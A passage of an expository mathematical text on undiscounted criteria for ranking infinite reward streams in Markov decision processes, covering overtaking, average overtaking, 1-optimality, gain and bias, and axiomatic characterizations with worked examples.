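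The criterion can also lead a single agent to put off an investment for ever. Suppose the agent earns 0 in each period until it invests, and 1 in every period afterwards. Its average is 1 whether it invests in period 1 or period 1,000,000, so delaying the investment by one more period never lowers the average. But an agent who always waits has an average of 0. Committing to a stationary policy prevents this, since "invest" is then optimal and "wait" is not. The existence of optimal stationary policies is therefore useful to the agent as well as mathematically convenient.

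An obvious repair is to give early rewards some weight by mixing the average with a discounted total. This restores strong monotonicity and keeps a numerical scale, but it gives up finite permutability and may leave the agent without an optimal policy. In an example from Flesch and colleagues, the agent earns 1 per period until it decides to switch, 0 in the period of the switch, and 1.5 in every period after that. The score is half the long-run average plus half a discounted total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Never switching scores 1, switching in period 1 scores 1.125, and switching in period 2 scores 1.1875. Each further delay makes the loss in the period of the switch count for less, so the score keeps rising towards 1.25 but never reaches it. No policy is optimal, because any switch can be improved by delaying it and never switching scores lowest.

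Adding the two quantities causes the problem, because a small discounted gain is then always worth another delay. Average overtaking and 1-optimality avoid this by comparing averages first and using what the average leaves out, such as the 2/3 for the repaired machine, only to break ties.

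## The overtaking criterion

The overtaking criterion compares running totals instead of averages, so a delay that loses reward counts against a policy. The agent who can delay an investment by any number of periods without lowering its average reward gets (0, 1, 1, 1, …) by investing in period 1 and (0, 0, 1, 1, …) by investing in period 2. From period 2 on, the first stream's running total is 1 higher, so the agent should not wait.

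Let the lead of u over v after T periods be u's running total minus v's. Under the overtaking criterion, u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of this lead as T grows is at least 0. This means that for any ε > 0, there is a date after which u's total is never more than ε below v's.

Strong monotonicity and finite permutability follow from the running totals, as they do for the ultrafilter rankings. If u is nowhere lower than v and higher by g in some period, its running total is at least g higher from then on, so u is strictly better. If v is u with two rewards swapped, their running totals are equal from the later of the two periods on, so the streams are equally good.

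The criterion also satisfies translation invariance, and it satisfies stationarity because a common first reward only delays the lead by one period. But it is not complete, and it has no numerical scale, since no function always gives the overtaking stream the higher score.

### From Bliss to running totals

The overtaking criterion ranks (7, 7, 7, …) above (6, 6, 6, …) because the first stream's running total is ahead by T after T periods. Ramsey's method of measuring shortfalls from Bliss cannot rank these streams when Bliss is 8, because both shortfalls are infinite. When both shortfalls are finite, the two methods agree. For example, the running total of (4, 7, 8, 8, …) minus that of (5, 6, 7, 8, 8, …) is −1, then 0, then 1 in every later period, which equals the difference between their shortfalls of 5 and 6.

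The economists Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi introduced the criterion in 1965 to compare plans for accumulating capital, and David Gale used it in 1967 for an economy with several sectors. Several versions are now in use. Geir Asheim and Bertil Tungodden distinguished two of them in 2004. Under *catching up*, u is at least as good as v if its running total is never lower from some date on. Under their version of *overtaking*, u is strictly better if its running total is higher at every date from some point on, and the streams are equally good if the totals are equal from some point on. The versions differ on pairs like these:

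| Pair of streams | Lower limit of the lead | Catching up | Asheim and Tungodden's overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) | First is better | First is better | Not ranked |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) | Equally good | First is better | First is better |

In the second pair, the first stream's lead is always positive but shrinks to 0. Lauwers saw ranking that stream higher as a form of impatience, which is a reason to prefer the lower limit.

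### Moving rewards between periods

Finite permutability and translation invariance together imply that moving an amount c from one period to another does not change how good a stream is. By finite permutability, a stream with c in period s and 0 everywhere else is as good as one with c in period t and 0 everywhere else. For any stream u, let v be u with c subtracted from its reward in period s. Adding v to the first stream gives u, and adding v to the second gives u with c moved from period s to period t. By translation invariance, these two sums are equally good.

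For example, (2, 0, 0, …) is as good as (0, 2, 0, …). Adding (3, 1, 0, …) to both shows that (5, 1, 0, …) is as good as (3, 3, 0, …).

Suppose two streams agree after period N. Finite permutability and translation invariance let us move all the rewards from periods 2 to N into period 1 of each stream without making it better or worse. The streams then differ at most in period 1, where each has the total of its first N rewards. If the totals are equal, the streams are equally good. Otherwise, the stream with the higher total is strictly better by strong monotonicity. So anyone who accepts these three conditions must rank such streams by these totals.

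In the generational reading, this is utilitarianism for any finite group of generations, and it rules out preferring (3, 3, 0, …) to (5, 1, 0, …) for being more equal. d'Aspremont (2007), in *Formal welfarism and intergenerational equity*, proves a related result without assuming translation invariance. If a ranking adds up well-being whenever only two people are affected, it must do so for any finite number of people. A society that adopts the rule for its present members therefore imposes it on later generations. d'Aspremont grants that this looks restrictive but sees an advantage in it, since each generation can expect later ones to reach the same judgements.

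### From finite sums to infinite streams

The three conditions also settle some comparisons between streams that never agree. Suppose u has at least as high a total as v over the first N periods and is never lower afterwards. Let w consist of v's first N rewards followed by u's later ones. Then u is at least as good as w, because u's total over the first N periods is at least as high and the two streams agree after that. By monotonicity, w is at least as good as v. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra studied the ranking made up of exactly these comparisons in a 2007 paper. This ranking is the weakest preorder that satisfies all three conditions.

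It does not rank (2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, …) against (1, 1, 1, …), because each stream is higher in infinitely many periods. Yet the first stream's cumulative lead is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, … and grows without limit. Ranking this pair requires a further condition that extends finite comparisons to infinite streams.

William Brock supplied one in 1970, in the first axiomatic characterization of the criterion. He required the ranking of two infinite streams to agree with the ranking of their sufficiently late truncations. Truncating a stream after T periods means replacing all later rewards with 0. The first of the two streams above has the higher sum no matter how late they are truncated, so it must be the better stream. Jonsson notes that the average reward criterion lacks even the property that u is at least as good as v whenever the late truncations of u are at least as good as those of v.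 Every truncated stream has an average of 0, so the criterion ranks the truncations of (0, 0, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) as equally good, but it ranks (1, 1, 1, …) above (0, 0, 0, …).

Asheim and Tungodden avoid the artificial ending in zeros by replacing the first T rewards of v with those of u and keeping the rest of v. If this hybrid is strictly better than v for every large enough T, then u must be strictly better than v. As d'Aspremont reports, they combine a condition of this kind with strong monotonicity, finite permutability and a form of translation invariance. Any ranking that meets all four conditions includes every comparison made by their overtaking criterion. For catching up, they use a stronger condition, which requires u to be strictly better than v whenever the hybrid is never worse than v from some T on and is strictly better for infinitely many T. Basu and Mitra return to Brock's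 approach in their 2007 characterization, adding consistency with truncations to their own three conditions.

The two approaches are equivalent under translation invariance, because adding v's rewards after period T to both truncated streams turns truncated v back into v and the other stream into the hybrid.

For the version with the lower limit, one more assumption is enough: if raising u's first reward by ε gives a stream at least as good as v for every ε > 0, then u itself is at least as good as v. When the lower limit of u's lead is 0, any such rise puts the raised stream ahead of v from some date on. The raised stream is then at least as good as v by consistency with truncations, so u is also at least as good as v by the extra assumption.

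Comparing truncations also makes the criterion depend on the order of the periods. d'Aspremont considers a version that requires u to have the higher total over every large enough finite set of periods, not just over the first T. The stream (2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, …) fails this test against (1, 1, 1, …), because a finite set of any size can consist entirely of periods in which its reward is 0. He proves that this version adds no comparisons to Basu and Mitra's weakest ranking, so all the further comparisons in the overtaking criterion depend on adding up rewards in the order they arrive. This is why Goodman and Lederman's Permutation Invariance excludes both overtaking and catching up.

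### A choice with no optimal policy

A policy is overtaking optimal if, from every starting state, its stream is at least as good as any other policy's. Because the criterion is incomplete, such a policy may not exist. Jonsson's choice between a first reward of 2 and a first reward of c, adapted from a 1968 example by Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller, shows how this can happen.

The process has three states. In the first, one action pays 2 and leads to the second state, while the other pays c and leads to the third. The process then alternates between the second and third states, paying 0 on the way from the second to the third and 2 on the way back. The first action therefore yields u = (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and the other yields v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …). With c = 0.5, the running totals are:

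| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of u | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Running total of v | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Lead of u | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In general, u's lead is 2 − c at odd horizons and −c at even ones. If c is at most 0, u is never behind and is strictly better. If c is at least 2, v is strictly better for the same reason. For any c strictly between 0 and 2, each stream is behind by a fixed amount at infinitely many horizons, so neither is at least as good as the other and no policy is optimal.

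Randomizing does not help. If the agent picks the first action with probability p, u's lead over the resulting stream is 1 − p times its lead over v, so both leads change sign at the same dates.

The overtaking criterion does not rank u and v across a troubling range of c. At c = 0.01, u is ahead by 1.99 half the time and behind by 0.01 the other half. At c = 1.99, u is ahead by only 0.01 half the time and behind by 1.99 the other half. The criterion ranks neither stream above the other in either case. Jonsson calls the overtaking criterion overselective and the average reward criterion unselective.

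One response is to compare running totals only at regular intervals. *Fixed‐step anonymous overtaking and catching‐up* (Asheim and Banerjee, 2010) axiomatizes criteria that combine overtaking or catching up with indifference to fixed-step permutations. If we compare the totals only at even dates, v is better for every positive c. But such rules violate stationarity. If we add a first period with a reward of 0 to both streams, u is better for every c below 2.

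### Ergodic processes

The three-state process alternates forever, so optimal policies might still exist in processes that settle down. A process is *ergodic* under a stationary policy if the probability of each state converges to a long-run value that does not depend on the starting state. For example, under "always repair" the machine's probability of working tends to 2/3 whether it starts out working or broken. The process is *geometrically* ergodic if the distance from the long-run values shrinks at least as fast as a decreasing geometric sequence.

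In 1965, B. W. Brown constructed a process without periodic behaviour in which no policy is overtaking optimal, though some stationary policy is best among the stationary ones. Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999), in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality*, gave a geometrically ergodic example in which no stationary policy is strongly overtaking optimal, even among stationary policies.

Strong overtaking usually requires the optimal policy's running total to be at least as high as its rival's at every date from some point on, so it doesn't allow recurring deficits, even if they shrink toward zero. Suppose the owner of the machine could sell it at the start for 5/3 and then receive 1 in every later period. The lead of "always repair" over selling is then 1/3, −1/6, 1/12, −1/24, …. Neither policy strongly overtakes the other, because the lead keeps changing sign, but they are equally good by the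 lower limit, because the lead tends to zero.

When there are finitely many states and actions and every stationary policy makes the process ergodic, a stationary policy's running total after T periods is T times its average, plus a constant, plus a remainder that shrinks to 0. The number of stationary policies is also finite, so for a given starting state, at least one has the highest constant among those with the highest average. By the lower limit, that policy is at least as good as every other stationary policy. Jonsson defines overtaking by the lower limit but cites Nowak and Vega-Amaya's example without distinguishing this definition from the strong one. In a finite process, the example can only be a problem for the strong definition.

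Policies that depend on the date are harder to analyze, because an agent can keep switching between actions and the running total may then never settle. Some processes still have optimal policies. Leizarowitz (1996), in *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, derives sufficient conditions and necessary conditions for such policies in processes with finitely many states. He also applies overtaking to the rewards an agent receives in each run of the process, instead of to their expected values.

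### Settling for a policy that nothing overtakes

A weaker notion of optimality requires only that no other policy beats the chosen one, rather than that the chosen one be at least as good as every other. According to Jonsson, studies of optimal economic growth have often used this weaker notion. In the three-state example, both actions are optimal in this sense when c is between 0 and 2. An optimal policy therefore exists, but the agent learns only that neither choice is a mistake.

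Even this weaker kind of optimal plan does not always exist. Gale discussed the problem of dividing a cake over infinitely many days. Suppose that eating an amount x gives a reward of √x. Infinitely many equal positive portions would exceed any cake, so every plan other than eating nothing has two days with different portions, such as 0.25 and 0.09. Eating 0.17 on each of those days instead raises their combined reward from 0.8 to about 0.82, and the new plan is ahead by that difference from the later day on. Eating nothing is worse than any other plan, so every plan is strictly worse than some other.

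The prospects are better with finitely many states and actions. *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan, 2017) studies a notion that L. E. Stern introduced in 1984. A policy is *sporadically overtaking optimal* if no rival has a strictly higher running total at every date from some point on. Equivalently, its running total must at least match each rival's at infinitely many dates, which may differ from rival to rival.

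Such a policy always has the highest possible average reward, but sporadic optimality is stricter than the average reward criterion. Suppose an agent can earn 1 in every period, or give up one period's reward to move to another state that also yields 1 in every period. Every policy has an average of 1, but only staying put is sporadically optimal, because moving leaves the agent's cumulative reward 1 lower from then on.

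Flesch and colleagues prove that if the process has no random transitions, some stationary policy is sporadically optimal from every starting state. They start with a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. If a rival policy were ahead of it at every date from some point on, the rival's lead would have to stay above some fixed positive amount. The lead could not shrink towards 0 because, with finitely many states, the process keeps returning to the same ones and only finitely many different loops are possible. An agent who discounts little enough would then prefer the rival, which contradicts the original policy's optimality.

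A policy can be sporadically optimal even when another has a clear advantage over it. Suppose an agent can either earn 0 for ever or alternate between earning 1 and losing 1. The second policy's running total is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so it is never behind and is ahead at every odd date. Earning 0 is still sporadically optimal because it is level at every even date. The second policy is strictly better by the lower limit, so requiring that no other policy be strictly better in that sense would rule out earning 0.

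With random transitions, a sporadically optimal policy may not exist. One of Flesch and colleagues' counterexamples works like an interest-free loan. The agent can borrow 1 once, at any date. In each period after that, there is an even chance that the lender calls in the loan, and the agent then repays it one period later. The expected running totals are:

| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
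| Borrow in period 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Borrow in period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Borrow in period 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Never borrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borrowing a period later is always better from some horizon on, because the loan is less likely to have been repaid. Borrowing at any date is better than never borrowing. Each policy's total therefore stays below some other policy's from some horizon on. But all the totals converge to 0, so the lower limit makes every policy equally good and therefore optimal. Sporadic overtaking leaves no policy optimal only because it counts differences that shrink to 0.

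A similar example refuted a conjecture in *Optimal choice for finite and infinite horizons* (Méder, Flesch and Peeters, 2012) that a sporadically optimal strategy always exists with discounting. The existence theorem also fails if the agent may randomize, even when the process itself is not random. Suppose the agent must always repay the loan in the period after it borrows. If it borrows with probability 1 − p in each period until it has borrowed, its expected running total at horizon T is the probability that it borrows in period T, which is p^(T−1)(1 − p). At horizon 10 this is about 0.001 for p = 0.5 and about 0.039 for p = 0.9. Among values of p below 1, a higher p eventually gives a higher expected total, but there is no highest value. At p = 1 the agent never borrows, so its total is 0.

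One might instead compare the rewards agents actually receive. Flesch and colleagues consider an agent who can repeatedly bet 1 at even odds. The expected reward is 0 whatever the agent does, so all policies are sporadically optimal. But an agent who bets until it is ahead by n and then stops will reach that lead with probability 1, provided there is no limit on its losses along the way. Stopping at n + 1 then almost certainly ends up better than stopping at n, so again there is no best policy.

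### Optimal at each horizon

None of these notions requires a policy to be best at any particular horizon. Suppose an agent earns 0 while it stays in one state, and can leave for a single reward of 1 followed by −3 in every later period. Staying for ever is overtaking optimal, because any agent who leaves falls further and further behind. Yet at each horizon T a different policy does better than staying, since an agent who leaves in period T is 1 ahead at that point.

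*Percolation Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a problem in which no strategy is optimal at every sufficiently long horizon. It instead discounts rewards and looks for a strategy that is nearly optimal at every sufficiently small discount rate.

Overtaking can also be useful to agents that discount. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) considers a reinforcement-learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among possibly infinitely many actions with random rewards. If rewards have no upper bound, many policies may have an infinite discounted total. Comparing their discounted running totals still favours policies that accumulate rewards faster. With a discount factor of 1, this comparison is the ordinary overtaking criterion. Since an optimal policy may not exist here either, the paper also measures how far a policy's expected total falls short of a chosen reference policy's at each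 finite horizon.

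## Average overtaking and 1-optimality

When two streams keep overtaking each other in total reward, average overtaking and 1-optimality rank them by the average difference between their totals so far. David Blackwell introduced 1-optimality for Markov decision processes in 1962, and Arthur Veinott introduced average overtaking in 1966. Every process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal by both criteria. But neither criterion has a numerical scale, even on a family of streams where two numbers completely describe each stream.

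### Two ways to average a lead

Under average overtaking, u is at least as good as v if u's average lead over v across the first T dates has a lower limit of at least 0 as T grows. The lead at each date is u's running total minus v's. The average reward criterion instead averages the rewards themselves.

In the three-state example, the first action yields (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and the second yields (c, 2, 0, 2, …). The first stream's lead alternates between 2 − c and −c, so its average tends to 1 − c. The first action is therefore optimal exactly when c is at most 1. With c = 0.5:

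| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the first stream | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average lead so far | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The overtaking criterion ranked neither stream higher at c = 0.01 or at c = 1.99. Average overtaking ranks the first action higher at c = 0.01, where its average lead is 0.99, and the second action higher at c = 1.99, where the first action's average lead is −0.99.

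1-optimality compares streams u and v by the sum of the differences u₁ − v₁, u₂ − v₂, …, discounted with a factor β below 1. The stream u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of this sum as β rises to 1 is at least 0. The limit, where it exists, is the Abel sum of the differences, and the limit of the average lead is their Cesàro sum. In the three-state example the differences are 2 − c, −2, 2, −2, …, and their discounted sum is 2/(1 + β) − c. With c = 0.5 this is about 0.553 for β = 0.9 and 0.505 for β = 0.99. The limit is again 1 − c.

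An agent with a fixed β below 1 discounts later rewards, but the limit as β rises to 1 does not favour early ones. Swapping the rewards at two dates changes the discounted total by an amount that shrinks to 0 in this limit, so the criterion satisfies finite permutability.

The normalised total that converges to the average reward includes a factor of 1 − β. 1-optimality leaves this factor out, because it would shrink every finite difference to 0, including the 1 − c of the three-state example.

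A stronger notion, now called Blackwell optimality, requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Every discounting agent prefers (1, 0, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, …), but the discounted difference, 1 − β, tends to 0 as β approaches 1, so the two streams are equally good under 1-optimality. Blackwell proved that every finite process has a stationary Blackwell-optimal policy, and such a policy is also 1-optimal.

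### Where the two criteria agree

In *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) study 1-optimality as a criterion for comparing the well-being of generations. They prove that the lower limit of the average lead is never above the lower limit of the discounted difference. So if u is at least as good as v by average overtaking, it is also at least as good by 1-optimality. Likewise, overtaking implies average overtaking, because if the lower limit of the lead is at least 0, so is the lower limit of its average.

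However, the two newer criteria can tie streams that the overtaking criterion ranks strictly. One example compares a stream that pays 1 in periods 2, 4, 8, 16, … and 0 otherwise with the same stream delayed by one period. The original's cumulative total is higher by 1 in periods 2, 4, 8, 16, … and equal in all others, so the overtaking criterion prefers the original. These periods become so rare that the average difference between the totals tends to 0, and the two newer criteria count the streams as equally good.

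Lippman (1969), in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, showed that in a process with finitely many states and actions, a policy is 1-optimal exactly when it is average overtaking optimal. Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, showed that this equivalence fails when the set of states is countably infinite.

A stream that Jonsson and Voorneveld use shows how the two averages can differ. It pays 1 in periods 4, 12, 48, … (twice the factorials 2, 6, 24, …) and −1 in periods 6, 24, 120, … (the factorials from 6 on). Its running total is 1 in periods 4 to 5, 12 to 23, 48 to 119 and so on, and 0 otherwise. Each stretch of zeros after the first runs from some factorial n to 2n − 1, so the total has been 0 in about half of all periods up to the end of that stretch. In the long run, the average of the running totals swings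 between 1/2 and 1.

Discounting also averages the running totals, but it spreads the weight over dates more gradually. If the periods from n onwards have a share x of the weight, those from 2n onwards have about x², so the periods between have about x − x², which is never more than 1/4. The discounted average therefore swings only between 3/4 and 1.

Suppose an agent can choose between this stream and a single reward of 0.6 in period 1. The stream is strictly better under 1-optimality, since 0.6 is less than 3/4, but average overtaking does not rank the two, since 0.6 lies between 1/2 and 1. A process with a separate state for each date can offer this choice, and it then has a 1-optimal policy but no average overtaking optimal policy. If the single reward were 0.8, 1-optimality would not rank the two either.

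If the agent in a finite process decides when to earn the 1 and when to give it back, it could produce the same stream. But it could also earn the first 1 and keep it, which is better than both options. This is why Lippman's theorem can hold for optimal policies even though the criteria disagree about some pairs of streams.

Flynn also found that with infinitely many states, a policy can be optimal by either criterion without having the highest average reward. This can happen only if some running averages never converge, since otherwise a stream with a higher average gains a lead in total reward that grows without limit. He gives conditions that rule this out, and stronger ones under which the two criteria are again equivalent. Hordijk and Sladky, in *Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming*, prove an equivalence for a family of Veinott's criteria under a Lyapunov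 condition, a kind of bound that keeps the process from drifting through its infinitely many states.

### What five axioms imply for optimal policies

Jonsson asks whether an agent who does not discount could reasonably use some other criterion that is just as selective and still yields optimal policies. He assumes strong monotonicity, finite permutability, stationarity and translation invariance. His fifth axiom is a weaker form of Brock's condition on truncated streams, which says that if all late enough truncations of u are strictly better than those of v, then u is at least as good as v. Overtaking, average overtaking and 1-optimality satisfy all five axioms.

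His first theorem is that if a preorder satisfies these axioms, any policy that is optimal under it among stationary policies is also average overtaking optimal among them.

The proof reduces the comparison of u and v to a comparison of one stream with its own delayed copy. Let s be the stream of u's leads over v. Each lead is the previous one plus that period's difference in rewards, so u − v equals s − (0, s), where (0, s) is s delayed by one period, with a 0 in front. If the leads stay bounded, translation invariance implies that u is at least as good as v exactly when s is at least as good as (0, s).

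In the three-state example with c = 0.5, s is (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, …). Suppose the second action were at least as good as the first, so that (0, s) is at least as good as s. Then (0, 0, s) is at least as good as (0, s) by stationarity, and therefore at least as good as s by transitivity. But s repeats every two periods, so s and (0, 0, s) differ only in their first two rewards, which add up to 1 in s and 0 in (0, 0, s). Strong monotonicity, finite permutability and translation invariance require ranking such streams by these sums, so s is strictly better than (0, 0, s), which is a contradiction.

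The same steps work whenever the leads repeat, with as many delays as the cycle has periods. It follows that u can be at least as good as v only if the leads average at least 0. When two stationary policies have the same average reward, the leads either repeat or approach a repeating pattern. Jonsson uses the axiom on truncated streams when the leads only approach a repeating pattern.

If u has a higher average than v, its running total exceeds v's by an amount that grows without limit, even after we subtract 1 from u's first reward. Late truncations of this reduced stream are strictly better than those of v, so the reduced stream is at least as good as v. By strong monotonicity, u is strictly better than v. Average overtaking also ranks u above v.

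An agent who accepts the five axioms may have no optimal policy, as happens under the overtaking criterion when c is between 0 and 2. But if the agent considers one of the two actions optimal, that action must be the first when c is below 1 and the second when c is above 1.

The theorem fails if any one of strong monotonicity, finite permutability, stationarity or translation invariance is dropped. For example, the rule that compares running totals only at even dates violates stationarity and chooses the second action at c = 0.5. A discounted total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … violates finite permutability. It gives the first stream 4/3 and the second c/2 + 2/3, so it still favours the first action at c = 1.2. Jonsson could not find a preorder to show that the axiom on truncated streams is necessary.

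### The compensation principle

Two further theorems give conditions under which a preorder ranks the streams from stationary policies exactly as average overtaking does. For the first, Jonsson adds two axioms to the five. One requires the preorder to rank every pair of streams that stationary policies can produce, which excludes the overtaking criterion. The other is a continuity axiom, which holds in Svensson's distance among others. Without it, the agent could strictly prefer one action at thresholds such as c = 1. Raising the first reward of either action's stream by any ε > 0 makes that stream better than the other, so by continuity each must be at least as good as the other.

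Jonsson concedes that he chose these two axioms out of necessity, not for a normative or economic reason. The last theorem replaces them and three of the original five by a principle from his work with Mark Voorneveld.

Suppose an agent must wait one period longer for a stream u and receives a reward c in the meantime. If u has an average, the *compensation principle* requires the agent to be indifferent to the delay when c equals that average. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) must be as good as (1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, …).

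The average of u is a natural measure of the loss from delaying u by one period. After T periods, the total reward from the delayed stream (0, u) is lower than the total from u by the T-th reward of u, which the delayed stream has not yet delivered. For (1, 1, 1, …) this shortfall is always 1. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) it alternates between 1 and 0, so it averages 1/2. If u has only finitely many non-zero rewards, its average is 0 and the delay loses nothing. In particular, (1, 0, 0, …) is as good as (0, 1, 0, …), so under this principle the agent does not discount.

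The second action in the three-state example also delays the first action's stream by one period and gives a reward of c in that period. The first action's stream averages 1, so the principle makes the two actions equally good at c = 1, and strong monotonicity ranks them for every other c.

Jonsson's third theorem is that strong monotonicity, translation invariance and the compensation principle are enough to obtain the average overtaking ranking on streams from stationary policies. The proof again uses the stream of leads s, and takes only a few steps when u and v have the same average:

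1. By translation invariance, u is at least as good as v exactly when s is at least as good as (0, s).
2. By the compensation principle, s is as good as (m, s), where m is the average lead.
3. So u is at least as good as v exactly when (m, s) is at least as good as (0, s). These streams differ only in their first reward, so by strong monotonicity this holds exactly when m is at least 0.

If u has the higher average, we can make the averages equal by lowering all of u's rewards after some late date by the same amount. If the date is late enough, the lowered stream is still ahead of v on average, so it is at least as good as v. By strong monotonicity, u is strictly better than the lowered stream, and therefore strictly better than v.

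Jonsson and Voorneveld had used the same three conditions to characterize 1-optimality for pairs of streams whose difference either has a finite total or eventually repeats. All three are necessary. The overtaking criterion satisfies all but the compensation principle. The average reward criterion violates only strong monotonicity, since it is indifferent to a one-period delay however large or small the compensation.

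The principle also bears on the dispute about whether ranking (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is a form of impatience. The second stream is the first one delayed without compensation, so under the principle the delay lowers its value by 1/2. Strong monotonicity and stationarity together already rule out treating the streams as equally good. An agent who ranks the first stream higher is not weighting early periods more heavily, because moving any single reward to a later period still makes no difference to how good the stream is.

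The principle is more convincing for some streams than for others. If a stream is *regular*, meaning that every sufficiently long stretch of periods has nearly the same average, Jonsson's five axioms already imply that no compensation other than its average could make the agent indifferent. The stream (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …) has an average of 1/2 but is not regular, because it contains ever longer runs of zeros and ones. The argument from repeated delays does not cover this stream, so one would have to accept the compensation of 1/2 on its own merits. The third theorem avoids this difficulty because its proof applies the principle only to streams of leads, which are regular when the policies are stationary.

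### Policies that depend on the date

An agent whose actions may depend on the date can produce streams whose leads are irregular or have no average, and the proof of the first theorem does not work for such streams. Jonsson leaves open whether the theorem holds for all policies in a finite process. It fails in infinite processes because 1-optimality satisfies the axioms but may select a policy that is not average overtaking optimal, as in the example with the single reward of 0.6.

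He does prove a result in the opposite direction, which holds for all policies, any number of states and actions, and even unbounded rewards. He extends the compensation principle to streams without an average by requiring that the upper limit of the running averages always be enough to compensate for a delay. For (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …), whose runs keep doubling in length, this upper limit is 2/3. If the running averages grow without bound, delaying the stream without compensation must not improve it. Under any preorder that satisfies this principle, strong monotonicity and translation invariance, every average overtaking optimal policy is optimal.

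### Gain and bias

For streams from stationary policies, both criteria reduce to comparing two numbers. The *gain* is the average reward. To find the *bias*, we subtract the gain from every reward and add up the differences, averaging the running totals if they oscillate. For example, (2, 0, 2, 0, …) has a gain of 1. Subtracting 1 leaves (1, −1, 1, −1, …), whose running totals alternate between 1 and 0, so the bias is 1/2.

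| Policy | Stream | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair the machine | (2, 0.5, 1.25, 0.875, …) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sell it for 5/3, then receive 1 per period | (5/3, 1, 1, 1, …) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Never repair it | (2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, …) | 0 | 4 |
| First action in the three-state example | (2, 0, 2, 0, …) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second action | (c, 2, 0, 2, …) | 1 | c − 1/2 |

If one stream has a higher gain, its average lead grows without limit. If the gains are equal, the average lead tends to the difference between the biases. For the two actions, this difference is 1/2 − (c − 1/2) = 1 − c. Average overtaking therefore ranks these streams by gain and breaks ties by bias. It ranks every pair because each stream has a gain and a bias.

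This order of priority also solves the problem of the agent who earns 1 per period until it switches, 0 in the period of the switch and 1.5 afterwards. When the agent added half the gain to half a discounted total, each further delay raised the score. Under average overtaking, any switch has a gain of 1.5 and beats never switching. Switching in period 1 has a bias of −1.5, while switching in period 2 has a bias of −2 because the agent earns 0.5 less than the gain in the period it waits, so it should switch at once.

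### Two numbers that do not fit into one

Basu and Mitra's theorem rules out a numerical scale for all streams, but its proof uses streams with complicated patterns of 0s and 1s. The following derivation shows that a scale need not exist even for the much simpler streams that stationary policies produce. The derivation does not come from Jonsson or the other works discussed here.

Consider a process with two states. The agent starts in the first, where one action gives reward 0 and another gives reward 1, and both lead to the second state. The agent stays there forever, choosing between the same two rewards at every step. A stationary policy may randomize, so let b be the probability of choosing 1 in the first state and g the probability of choosing it in the second. The expected rewards are (b, g, g, g, …), and both b and g can take any value from 0 to 1.

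The gain of this stream is g and its bias is b − g. Average overtaking therefore ranks such streams by g first and, if g is equal, by b. For example, (0, 0.6, 0.6, …) ranks above (1, 0.5, 0.5, …). After 12 periods its running total is 6.6, against 6.5 for the other stream, and its lead grows from then on.

Suppose a real-valued function W represented this ranking. For each g, the stream (1, g, g, …) is strictly better than (0, g, g, …), so their scores are the endpoints of an interval of positive length. If h is larger than g, then (0, h, h, …) is strictly better than (1, g, g, …), so the interval for h lies entirely above the interval for g. Since g can take uncountably many values, there would be uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, so W cannot exist, for the same reason as in Basu and Mitra's proof.

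The result holds without averaging, because strong monotonicity, finite permutability and translation invariance require this order. The stream with the higher g has the higher total up to some date and is never lower afterwards. The overtaking criterion therefore ranks these streams the same way and has no numerical scale for them either.

The example depends on randomization. Without it, b and g can only be 0 or 1, and the four possible streams, from worst to best, are (0, 0, 0, …), (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …). Numbering them 1 to 4 represents the ranking. Any finite process has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so they can always be numbered this way, although we have to find the order first and the numbers only restate it.

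Always choosing 1 is optimal here, whether or not the agent can randomize, so the choice is not difficult. But without a scale, we cannot assign every suboptimal policy a single number that summarizes how good it is.

One can report both numbers instead, or use a larger number system. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes to value undiscounted streams by their hyperreal sums. If ω is the sum of (1, 1, 1, …), then (b, g, g, …) sums to b + (ω − 1)g. Raising g by any positive real number increases this sum by an infinite amount, which no change in b can offset. The choice of ultrafilter does not affect the ranking of these streams, because the difference between any two streams' partial sums eventually stops changing sign.

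### Scalar rewards and vector rewards

A related question in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn from rewards, is whether one number per step is enough to express a goal. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out which preferences can be expressed this way.

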